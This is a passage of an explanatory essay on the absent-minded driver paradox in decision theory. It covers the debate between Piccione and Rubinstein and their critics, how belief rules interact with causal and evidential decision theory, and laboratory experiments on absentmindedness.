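If he acted on this at every exit, his expected payoff as judged in the bar would be only 1. His belief would also be out of date, since a driver who continues only a third of the time seldom reaches the second exit. He should then give the first exit a probability of ¾, which makes p = ½ the best choice. Further recalculation gives 5/12, then 11/24, approaching 4/9. At 4/9 he has no reason to change, because a driver who continues with that probability gives the first exit a probability of 9/13, and 4/9 is the best choice given that belief. Exiting with probability 5/9 is therefore the only rule he would keep after reconsidering. Its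 expected payoff as judged in the bar is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the original plan's 4/3 and also less than he would get by tossing a fair coin.

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two principles. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his tastes or information change. The other is that a person should always maximise his expected payoff given what he believes at the time. In more familiar cases of changing one's mind, such as giving in to temptation, the person's preferences shift, but the driver's stay the same throughout.

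### Changing a plan that a later self will follow

A strategy is time consistent if, at every information set it reaches, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff given the agent's beliefs there. With perfect recall, a strategy is time consistent exactly when it is ex ante optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein extend this equivalence to agents that are not absentminded and forget only their own actions. The equivalence fails for an agent that forgets chance events.

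In the match-nature game, for example, the best plan is to stop after left, continue after right and guess "right". An agent that has seen chance go left gets 2 by stopping, but would get 3 if it could continue and then guess "left". The plan is therefore not time consistent, even though the agent never reaches the same information set twice.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, finds this conclusion hard to make sense of. By the time the agent has to guess, it has forgotten what it saw. It has no way of knowing that the plan has changed, so it will assume that it continued after right, guess "right" and lose 6. Battigalli proposes a weaker test called constrained time consistency. An agent that reconsiders may change its present action and its actions at information sets that the plan never reaches, but it must expect to follow the plan everywhere else. Every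 ex ante optimal plan passes this test, but so do some inferior ones, such as continuing only after left and guessing "left", which is worth 2.5 instead of 3.

In their rejoinder, Piccione and Rubinstein accept this test for a team whose members cannot communicate, but they doubt that forgetting information always means losing the ability to pass on an order. An officer at the front may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to order it to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember its conclusion. Battigalli answers that any such message should appear in the tree, which would then describe a different problem. An agent that could send itself the order "guess left" would get 3.5, the same as with perfect recall.

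### Choosing only the present action

In the best-known reply to the paradox, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) apply a similar restriction to the driver. They agree that he has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, but deny that this produces an inconsistency. At an exit he controls only what he does there. He knows the same reasoning will lead him to the same choice at the other exit, but he cannot make that choice from where he is, so he has to take it as given.

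Suppose he takes it as given that he continues with probability ⅔ at the other exit. His two options are then

leave now: ⅗ × 0 + ⅖ × 4 = 8/5

continue now: ⅗ × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + ⅖ × 1 = 8/5.

He cannot gain by changing what he does here, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included this approach in their original paper, under the name "modified multiself", after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They prove that, under this approach, an agent never has reason to depart from any ex ante optimal behavioural strategy.

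Other expectations about the other exit would undermine themselves.

| Probability of continuing at the other exit | Belief that this is the first exit | Leave now | Continue now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5/6 | 6/11 | 1.82 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

If the driver expects to continue at the other intersection with probability less than ⅔, he should continue at this one with certainty, and if he expects to continue with probability more than ⅔, he should leave with certainty. His choice now can match that expectation only if the probability is exactly ⅔.

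The top and bottom rows are the two pure strategies, and both fail, so a driver with no random device still has no stable plan. Piccione and Rubinstein report that Aumann and colleagues think this case is not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein do not take a random device for granted, and they reply that the paradox appears "in full strength" here.

In his 2008 draft, Schwarz also objects that the reply works only for particular payoffs, and that no probability passes the test if there is a second motel at the first exit. But a fair coin does pass. A driver who expects to toss one at the other exit gets 2 on average whether he leaves or continues, and deciding by a fair coin is also the best plan he can make in the bar.

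Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same probability without a planning stage. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, he replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be called on first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability ⅔. The game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, so Gilboa has to require that they behave alike to recover the driver's problem. Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to believe that anyone at an exit would see himself as two such agents. They add that the paradox cannot arise in this game, because the game assumes that whoever acts at one exit has no control over a later one.

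The approach extends to games with several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) define equilibria on this basis and prove that every finite game has one, whereas the usual kinds may not exist under imperfect recall.

### If both actions are equally good, why toss the coin?

Aumann and colleagues' reply gives the driver no reason to depart from his plan, but it does not obviously give him a reason to follow it. If leaving and continuing are both worth 8/5, so is any random choice between them, and he could expect to do just as well by driving on without randomising.

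Schwarz takes this point further in a draft. The two actions are equally good only because the driver expects to continue with probability ⅔ at the other exit. But if the driver is indifferent at this exit, he must be just as indifferent at the other, and it is unclear why he should expect to continue there with probability ⅔ rather than some other probability.

The driver's expectation can also be right on average even when his plan is poor. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, notes that the driver can be in a stable state of indecision as long as the expected probability of continuing is ⅔. Suppose he uses the same coin at both exits, but on half of his trips it makes him continue with probability ⅓ and on the other half with probability 1. At an exit he does not know which coin he is using. Counting visits as before, leaving and continuing are again worth 8/5 each, so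 he has no reason to change what he does. Yet when he plans in the bar, each coin is worth only 1, the same as driving to the motel. The ⅔ plan therefore cannot be justified solely by the fact that leaving and continuing are worth the same at an exit.

A defender of the plan can also appeal to the driver's reasoning in the bar, where he made the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Aumann and colleagues as saying that an absentminded driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. On this view, the driver tosses his coin because he planned to, and his indifference at the exit means only that he has no reason there to override the plan. A single departure doesn't lower his expected payoff, but if he always continues when he is indifferent, he gets 1 instead of 4/3.

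On this answer, the driver's reason for following the plan does not come from comparing his options at the exit. Someone who thinks a choice must be justified by its expected payoff at the time will not accept this. The indifference, however, depends on how the driver calculates that payoff, and in particular on how he forms his beliefs about where he is.

### Two ways to divide belief between the exits

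The figure of 3/5 comes from giving each exit a probability proportional to how often the driver is there. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that keeps each route's probability as it was in the bar and divides it equally among the exits the route reaches. Under the ⅔ plan, one third of trips end at the first exit and two thirds reach both exits, so the driver gives the first exit a probability of ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ⅔.

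Philosophers know this disagreement from the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre, 2024) discusses a version in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin and wakes Beauty on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. She forgets Monday's waking before Tuesday's and cannot tell them apart. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Counting wakings gives ⅓, the answer of "thirders", while dividing the probability of each coin result among its wakings gives ½, the answer of "halfers".

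The choice of rule changes what the driver thinks his trip is worth. Over 900 nights with the ⅔ plan he collects 1,200 in total, or 4/3 a night. He collects all of it on nights when he reaches both exits, so counting by visits counts each payoff twice, and the average over 1,500 visits is 2,400/1,500 = 8/5. Grove and Halpern, whose argument Piccione and Rubinstein report, point out that this is odd, because in the bar the driver would consider 4/3 a fair exchange for the trip, but he would refuse it on reaching an exit, even though he knew all along that he would reach one. With the rule that divides each course of play, the trip is worth 4/3 in both places.

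This shift can occur even when the agent makes no decisions. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, consider a passenger in a car that leaves the road with probability ½ at each of two exits. Before the start, the passenger should assign probability ½ to the car leaving at the first exit. If the passenger later finds that the car is at an exit, and weights each possible trip by the number of exits the car reaches, that probability falls to ⅓. Aumann and colleagues conclude that under absentmindedness probabilities can change without new information. Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, takes the same view of the driver, and argues that his valuation of his strategy changes when he reaches an exit but that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning it as a result.

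Neither rule has won general acceptance. Piccione and Rubinstein adopt the first but have no firm view about which is right. Button and colleagues give two arguments against halving, and Conitzer (2015), in *A devastating example for the Halfer Rule*, attacks one way of extending halving to other cases. Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, thinks the answer depends on whether rationality directly constrains how a person's beliefs change over time. He finds halving the most plausible answer if it does, and thinks thirding follows if it does not.

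### Matching beliefs to a theory of choice

Whether a belief rule leads to good choices depends on which decision theory the agent combines it with. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what the agent should expect on learning that it will take that action. Under the causal theory, a driver at an exit considers varying only his present action, as Aumann and colleagues do. Under the evidential theory, he assumes that he does the same thing at both exits, because he is in the same state of mind at each.

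Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two theories disagree. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave a second one, which holds a small sum. Evidential theory recommends leaving the second box, while causal theory recommends taking both because the agent's choice can no longer affect what is in them. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that the agent might be in a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. The agent could then cause the predictor to fill the closed box by leaving the second one, so causal theory might recommend that too. An agent that cannot tell the simulation from the real choice is in the same position as the driver, because it visits one information set twice.

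A bet shows which belief rules work with which theories. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, chance goes left or right with equal probability, and the agent visits an information set once after left and twice after right. On every visit someone offers the agent a bet that pays G if chance went left and costs 1 if it went right. An agent that always accepts gains G half the time and loses 2 half the time, so judged from the outset it should accept only if G is more than 2.

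An agent that counts visits gives left a probability of ⅓. If it reasons causally, it considers one bet at a time and accepts if ⅓G is more than ⅔, which means G must be above 2. An agent that divides each course of play gives left a probability of ½. If it reasons evidentially, it assumes that it accepts on both visits or neither, and compares ½G with ½ × 2, so G must again be above 2. The other two combinations give the wrong threshold. An agent that divides each course but considers one bet at a time ignores the second loss, and one that counts visits but assumes two bets includes that loss twice.

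| Theory and belief rule | Smallest G it requires | Driver's stable probability of continuing | Worth in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, counting visits | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Evidential, dividing each course | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Causal, dividing each course | 1 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Evidential, counting visits | 4 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Piccione and Rubinstein object to the second belief rule using a bet with G = 1.1. An agent that accepts the bet on every visit loses 0.45 on average. The objection succeeds against an agent that considers one bet at a time, but an evidential agent with the same beliefs would reject the bet.

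The same pairings make the driver's plan stable. The causal driver who counts visits values both actions at 8/5, so he is indifferent between them. The evidential driver who divides each course of play gives disaster, home and motel the same probabilities as he did in the bar, so he still values each p at 4p − 3p² and strictly prefers ⅔ to any other probability.

An evidential driver who counts visits values p at twice that amount divided by 1 + p, the expected number of visits. This value is highest when p is about 0.53. Schwarz credits Rabinowicz with the formula and points out that Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation mixes two approaches. They let the driver change his behaviour at both exits, as in evidential theory, but keep his belief at 3/5 even though it should change with his choice.

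In the remaining pairing, the driver divides the probability of each course of play between the exits it reaches, as a halfer does, and varies only his present action. Leaving and continuing are then equally good when he expects to continue with probability 0.74. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, argues that even this is unstable. A halfer who tosses a fair coin at an exit thinks it has an even chance of letting him continue. If he considers only the case in which this is the first exit, that chance drops to ⅓, because he assigns half the probability of trips that pass the first exit to being at the second. This lowers the value he gives to tossing a coin. By the formula in Schwarz's draft, a driver who expects to continue with probability 0.74 values leaving and continuing at 1.49 each, but a coin with that bias at only 1.32. He would always prefer to act without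 the coin, but would regret that decision once he had made it.

Tewolde and colleagues credit several philosophers and computer scientists, among them Briggs (2010) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), with working out which belief rule suits which theory of choice. These results weaken any argument that rejects a belief rule because it leads to bad choices, since the theory of choice may be at fault, but they do not show which rule is true. For example, Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* compares the rules in games where the payoffs of separate wakings add up. In these games, a causal agent that counts wakings always gets the highest total on average, while a causal halfer sometimes does not.

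### Stable rules that are not the best

A causal agent that counts visits will keep to the ex ante optimal plan, but it may also keep to a much worse one. This is because the plans it keeps to are exactly those that satisfy the first-order conditions for optimality, as Tewolde and colleagues prove.

Suppose the driver becomes slightly more likely to take some action at every exit. To first order, the effect on his expected payoff is the sum of the effects of making the change at each exit alone, each weighted by the probability that he reaches that exit. Dividing these probabilities by the expected number of exits he reaches gives his beliefs about where he is. An action's slope, the rate at which his expected payoff changes with the action's probability, is therefore the action's value to the causal driver multiplied by that expected number. Under the ⅔ plan, he reaches 5/3 exits on average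 and values both actions at 8/5, so each slope is 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3.

Suppose, for example, that at every exit someone offers the driver 1.5 to stop there. If he plans to refuse and use his die, he values going on at 1.6, so he refuses each time and gets 4/3 on average. If he plans to accept, he knows that any exit he reaches is the first. Refusing could at best take him to the second exit, where he would accept 1.5 anyway, so he has no reason to change his plan. Both plans are stable, but accepting is better because it gets him 1.5 instead of 4/3. An evidential driver who divides each course of play compares the two plans as wholes and accepts.

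An evidential agent can also stay with a suboptimal strategy. Tewolde and colleagues report Oesterheld and Conitzer's result that every ex ante optimal strategy is stable for the evidential agent, and every strategy stable for the evidential agent is stable for the causal one. Neither statement holds in reverse. In the three-action tree, a causal agent may stay with C and X, while an evidential agent would switch to a coin toss between L and R. But because the evidential agent reconsiders only one information set at a time, it may stay with R and Y, which is also suboptimal.

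### Disputes about the model and about rationality

Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by two questions: whether the driver makes a plan before he starts, and whether he can control at one exit what he will do at a later one. Much of the disagreement is about which situation the tree describes. Halpern (1997) assumes that the driver reviews his plan only at the first exit he reaches. If the driver knows this, he knows that he is at the first exit when he reviews the plan, and continuing with probability ⅔ is still best. Lipman (1997) describes a driver who expects to follow whatever rule he picks now at every later exit too. This driver's only stable rule is to continue with probability 4/9. Lipman objects to the idea that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him.

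Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate the issue with a computer program that works out the rational rule at each exit. The driver then types Y to carry it out, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some fixed probability q from then on. Intuitively, a rational driver should type Y for any q. But if the program continues with probability ⅔ and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, N is better for every q between 0 and ⅔, by the first calculation in this section. The driver would always type Y only if the program continued with probability 4/9, and Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it is easy to devise a test that this program fails.

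But the keyboard changes the problem, because what the driver types at the first exit can affect what he does at the second. If q is ⅓, always typing Y is worth 4/3 as judged from the bar, while typing N one time in four is worth 1.375. The option to erase the program gives the driver a small memory, and the best plan for the new tree makes some use of it. If a driver really can bind his later self, his decision tree should include that power, and the plan he makes in the bar should allow for it.

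Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same tree. Aumann and colleagues say that the driver can't control his action at an exit where he isn't. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why he should expect to change his mind only at this exit, when everything will look the same at the other one. Both points can be true, since his choice here may be good evidence of his choice there without causing it. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about whether he should take that evidence into account.

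Whether the driver should act on a calculation made at the exit is also a question about rationality. Piccione and Rubinstein do not firmly resolve the paradox, but they call committing to the strategy that was optimal at the outset "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They mention that one way to defend this rule is to reject the calculation altogether. In the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent weighs its options against states of the world that do not depend on what it does. "Being at the second exit" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. Halpern and Pass likewise define equilibrium for forgetful players who commit to their strategies before the game starts.

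A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, applies "updateless" decision theory to the problem. It treats the driver as a procedure that receives a random string at each exit and returns "exit" or "continue". The procedure calculates the payoff of the whole trip for each way of assigning answers to strings, and chooses the assignment with the highest payoff, which returns "exit" for a third of the strings. This calculation doesn't involve working out which exit the driver has reached, so arriving at one gives him no reason to change the plan.

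## What do people do when an experiment makes them absentminded?

When they reach an exit, people in laboratory experiments tend to leave the highway more often than they had planned. The reason is less clear, partly because it is hard to make anyone absentminded on purpose. A subject who faces the same decision again a minute later will remember having made it.

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot induce absentmindedness. So they tested Gilboa's version of the problem, in which two people share the driver's payoff and each decides at one exit without knowing which. When subjects kept getting new partners, their choices came close to the ex ante optimal probability. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that fixed pairs in the same experiment learned to have one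 partner exit and the other continue, which beats any rule that both follow. Nobody in it forgot anything or made a plan in advance, so it cannot show whether a forgetful person departs from a plan. Deck and Sarangi add that subjects may care about their partner's payoff as well as their own.

### Too many maps to remember

Deck and Sarangi made their subjects forget by dividing their attention. They gave handheld computers to 54 students in busy places such as a student union. In each of 30 five-second rounds, a student saw a map of a highway with three payoffs between $1 and $5, pressed "exit" or "stay", and also matched a letter for 10 cents. Each of the 15 maps appeared twice, never in consecutive rounds. The student's first choice on a map applied to the first exit, and the second choice applied to the second exit. The map appeared again even if the student had chosen to exit the first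 time, so seeing it did not reveal an earlier decision to stay.

The students then took a memory test that mixed old and new maps. Excluding maps from the first and last rounds, which people remember best, they averaged 7.5 correct answers out of 14, compared with 7 for pure guessing. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones. Their memory was very poor, though perhaps slightly better than chance.

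| Payoffs at first exit, second exit and end of road | Best probability of exiting | Exited on first appearance | Exited on second appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 25% | 77% | 71% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 67% | 65% | 67% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 75% | 69% | 69% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0% | 64% | 62% |

The map with payoffs of 1, 5 and 2 is the original driver's problem with 1 added to each payoff. Students exited about twice as often as they should have, and their choices earned about $1.80 on average, less than the $2 they would have got by always staying.

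To find out what the students would plan, Deck and Sarangi then asked them to program an imaginary car either to take every exit or to stay on the road throughout, with no time limit for deciding. On the 1, 5, 2 map, 54% of students programmed the car to stay on the road but had taken the first exit themselves, as did 57% on the 2, 5, 3 map. In the published version, *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (2009), Deck and Sarangi conclude that this behaviour is consistent with a large share of subjects falling into the driver's paradox.

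*Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013) points out a flaw in this comparison. The car could follow only a pure strategy, whereas a student deciding afresh at each appearance could randomise. On the 1, 5, 2 map, the best program for the car is to stay, but the best behavioural strategy takes each exit it reaches with probability one third. Someone who followed both perfectly would therefore seem to break the plan on five trips out of nine on average, taking the first exit on three and the second on two.

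The students' choices also hardly depended on the best strategy. On five of the six maps, between 62% and 77% exited, although the best probability of exiting ranged from 0 to 75%. With payoffs of 2, 5 and 4, even a driver who thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit should stay, because leaving is worth 3.5 on average and staying 4. Yet 64% took the first exit. Only 36% did when every payoff on that map was $1 lower, which doesn't change the best strategy. Deck and Sarangi find this puzzling. Haste or a habit of pressing "exit" may explain part of it, and neither involves a change of plan.

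However, the students were not pressing buttons at random. On the three maps with the highest payoff at the end of the road, over 40% of the students stayed every time, which a student pressing at random would do less than 2% of the time.

There is also little sign that the students randomised. On the 1, 5, 2 map, 73% of them made the same choice both times. If each student had independently exited with probability 65% each time, only about 55% would have repeated their choice. Many of them probably leaned strongly towards one action.

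### Choosing the probability directly

Levati and colleagues removed the time limit and gave their subjects a random device for both planning and acting. Their 144 students in Jena, Germany, filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls, each marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one ball at each exit they reached. A student who put in 67 "continue" balls continued with probability 67% at each exit. During 15 minutes of practice, the students could enter any payoffs and any mix of balls and see the expected payoff.

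In the planning stage, the students chose one urn for each of 56 maps, and the computer used it at both exits. The maps combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours, which made individual maps harder to remember. Randomising was best for ten of the sets, and a fixed rule was best for the other four. In the action stage, the students saw each of the same maps and 16 extra ones twice and chose an urn afresh each time, making 144 choices with no feedback on earnings until the end. They earned €35.40 on average for about two hours.

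Levati and colleagues relied on the number of maps to make half the students forget, which they call induced absentmindedness. These students could still use time as a clue, because a map seen late in the session was more likely to be a repeat. For the other half, absentmindedness was imposed: the computer decided at random which of a student's two urns to use at which exit, so even a perfect memory would not have told them where they were. These students still saw the maps at separate times, because anyone asked for both urns together could have filled one with "continue" balls and the other with "exit" balls. On all ten maps that called for randomising, that would have done better than using the same urn twice.

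The two sides of the theoretical dispute predict different choices at an exit. With payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, ten times the driver's, the best plan is to continue with probability ⅔. On Aumann and colleagues' reasoning, a student should still choose ⅔ in the action stage. On Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, the student should subtract from ⅔ the probability of being at the second exit after having continued at the first. Half of all appearances are second appearances, and under the ⅔ plan the student has continued before two thirds of those, so this probability is ⅓ and the calculation gives ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓. If the student's belief must also fit the new choice, the answer is 4/9, the driver's stable rule. For any of the ten payoff sets, the stable choice is two thirds of the best plan.

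| Payoffs | Best plan | Stable choice after recalculating | Planned | Chosen when absentmindedness was induced | Chosen when it was imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 30 | 75% | 50% | 63% | 46% | 57% |
| 0, 40, 10 | 67% | 44% | 77% | 49% | 73% |
| 10, 50, 20 | 67% | 44% | 63% | 44% | 59% |
| 30, 70, 30 | 50% | 33% | 53% | 35% | 42% |
| 30, 50, 10 | 25% | 17% | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| Average of all ten sets | 53% | 35% | 56% | 39% | 47% |

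*Average probability of continuing, for five of the ten sets of payoffs that call for randomising.*

The plans were good on average. They followed the best probabilities closely from one set of payoffs to the next (correlation 0.91), though they were too high where the best probability was low. But students did not calculate them exactly. They continued 14 percentage points more often with payoffs of 0, 40, 10 than with 10, 50, 20, although the two sets differ only by a constant and so have the same best plan. A payoff of zero at the first exit may have put them off leaving, just as Deck and Sarangi's students left less often when the first exit paid $1 instead of $2.

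In the action stage, the average probability of continuing fell for all ten sets. Levati and colleagues divided each half of the students into two groups, one of which also had to guess which exit they were at, and the probability fell in all four groups. The fall was statistically significant at the 5% level in 35 of the 40 comparisons, and the five exceptions were all under imposed absentmindedness. On average, the probability dropped by 18 percentage points when absentmindedness was induced and by 7 when it was imposed.

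These changes cost the students very little. With payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, continuing with probability 4/9 instead of ⅔ at both exits lowers the expected payoff by about 1.5 units, or one euro cent. With payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, the students' choices in the action stage were closer to the optimum than their plans were.

### What might lie behind the change

Confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because over 90% of the planning choices were exactly right when a fixed rule was best. Carelessness does not explain it well either. A student who stopped paying attention might drift towards an even mix of balls, but for payoffs of 30, 50 and 10, the average plan was already below 50% and the later choices were even lower.

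Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation does not seem to explain one result. When the payoffs were 50 for leaving at the first exit, 10 for leaving at the second and 30 for continuing past both, the best rule was always to exit, and neither side of the dispute gives students a reason to change it. The students planned to continue only 2% of the time, but they continued 23% of the time in the action stage. Someone who felt sure of being at the second exit would continue, since that pays 30 rather than 10. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were.

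The students' guesses support this idea. For payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, those with induced absentmindedness continued 84% of the time when they guessed "first exit" and 32% when they guessed "second". Some may have remembered the map, although most bets on the guesses were cautious and regressions found only a small effect of the actual exit. Students with imposed absentmindedness could guess no better than chance, but they still continued 75% of the time when they guessed "first" and 59% when they guessed "second". They seem partly to have decided where they were and acted on that, instead of weighing both possibilities. This cannot be the full explanation, because for some other payoffs they continued less often than planned even when they guessed "first".

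Every student planned first and acted afterwards, so fatigue or practice could also have changed their choices, even without absentmindedness. In the imposed group that made guesses, the probability of continuing fell by about 4 points over the action stage, although these students could infer nothing from the time about which exit they were at. The average gap between planning and acting in that group was only 6 points. A group that planned twice, with no action stage in between, would have shown how much of the drop comes with time alone.

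The averages also don't show how many students wanted to randomise. An average of 49 "continue" balls could mean that every student put in 49, or that about half filled the urn with "continue" balls and the rest put in none. A student who dislikes leaving things to chance could plan always to continue and later switch to always exiting. Such switches would lower the average just as a small change by every student would.

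The evidence for a real change between planning and acting is still fairly strong, because the change appeared for all ten sets of payoffs and even when memory could not help. The evidence that the driver's calculation caused the change is much weaker. On the reading Levati and colleagues prefer, the calculation gives the same answer whether absentmindedness is induced or imposed, so it does not explain why the drop was more than twice as large in the induced groups. The experiment also does not count against Aumann and colleagues' view of what a rational driver should do, since people may fail to do it.

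### Later experiments

Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues (2020), in *Temptation and Retirement Accounts*, recast the driver as an investor. Their subjects first planned and then made a choice between a safe asset that pays 1 and a risky one that pays 0 or 4. They report that a significant number abandoned a safe plan for the risky asset. But chance determines what the risky asset pays, while the driver's payoff from leaving depends on his own earlier action. A change of mind in this game may therefore reflect ordinary temptation or a changed attitude to risk. The subjects also chose only between fixed actions, so the experiment does not test whether people randomise.

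There seems to be no published replication of either highway experiment. The only paper that the economics index IDEAS lists as citing *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* is the one by Levati and colleagues, which appears in two versions. The works it lists as citing Gilboa's comment include no later experiment with the driver. Both lists omit the retirement study, so they may omit other studies too.
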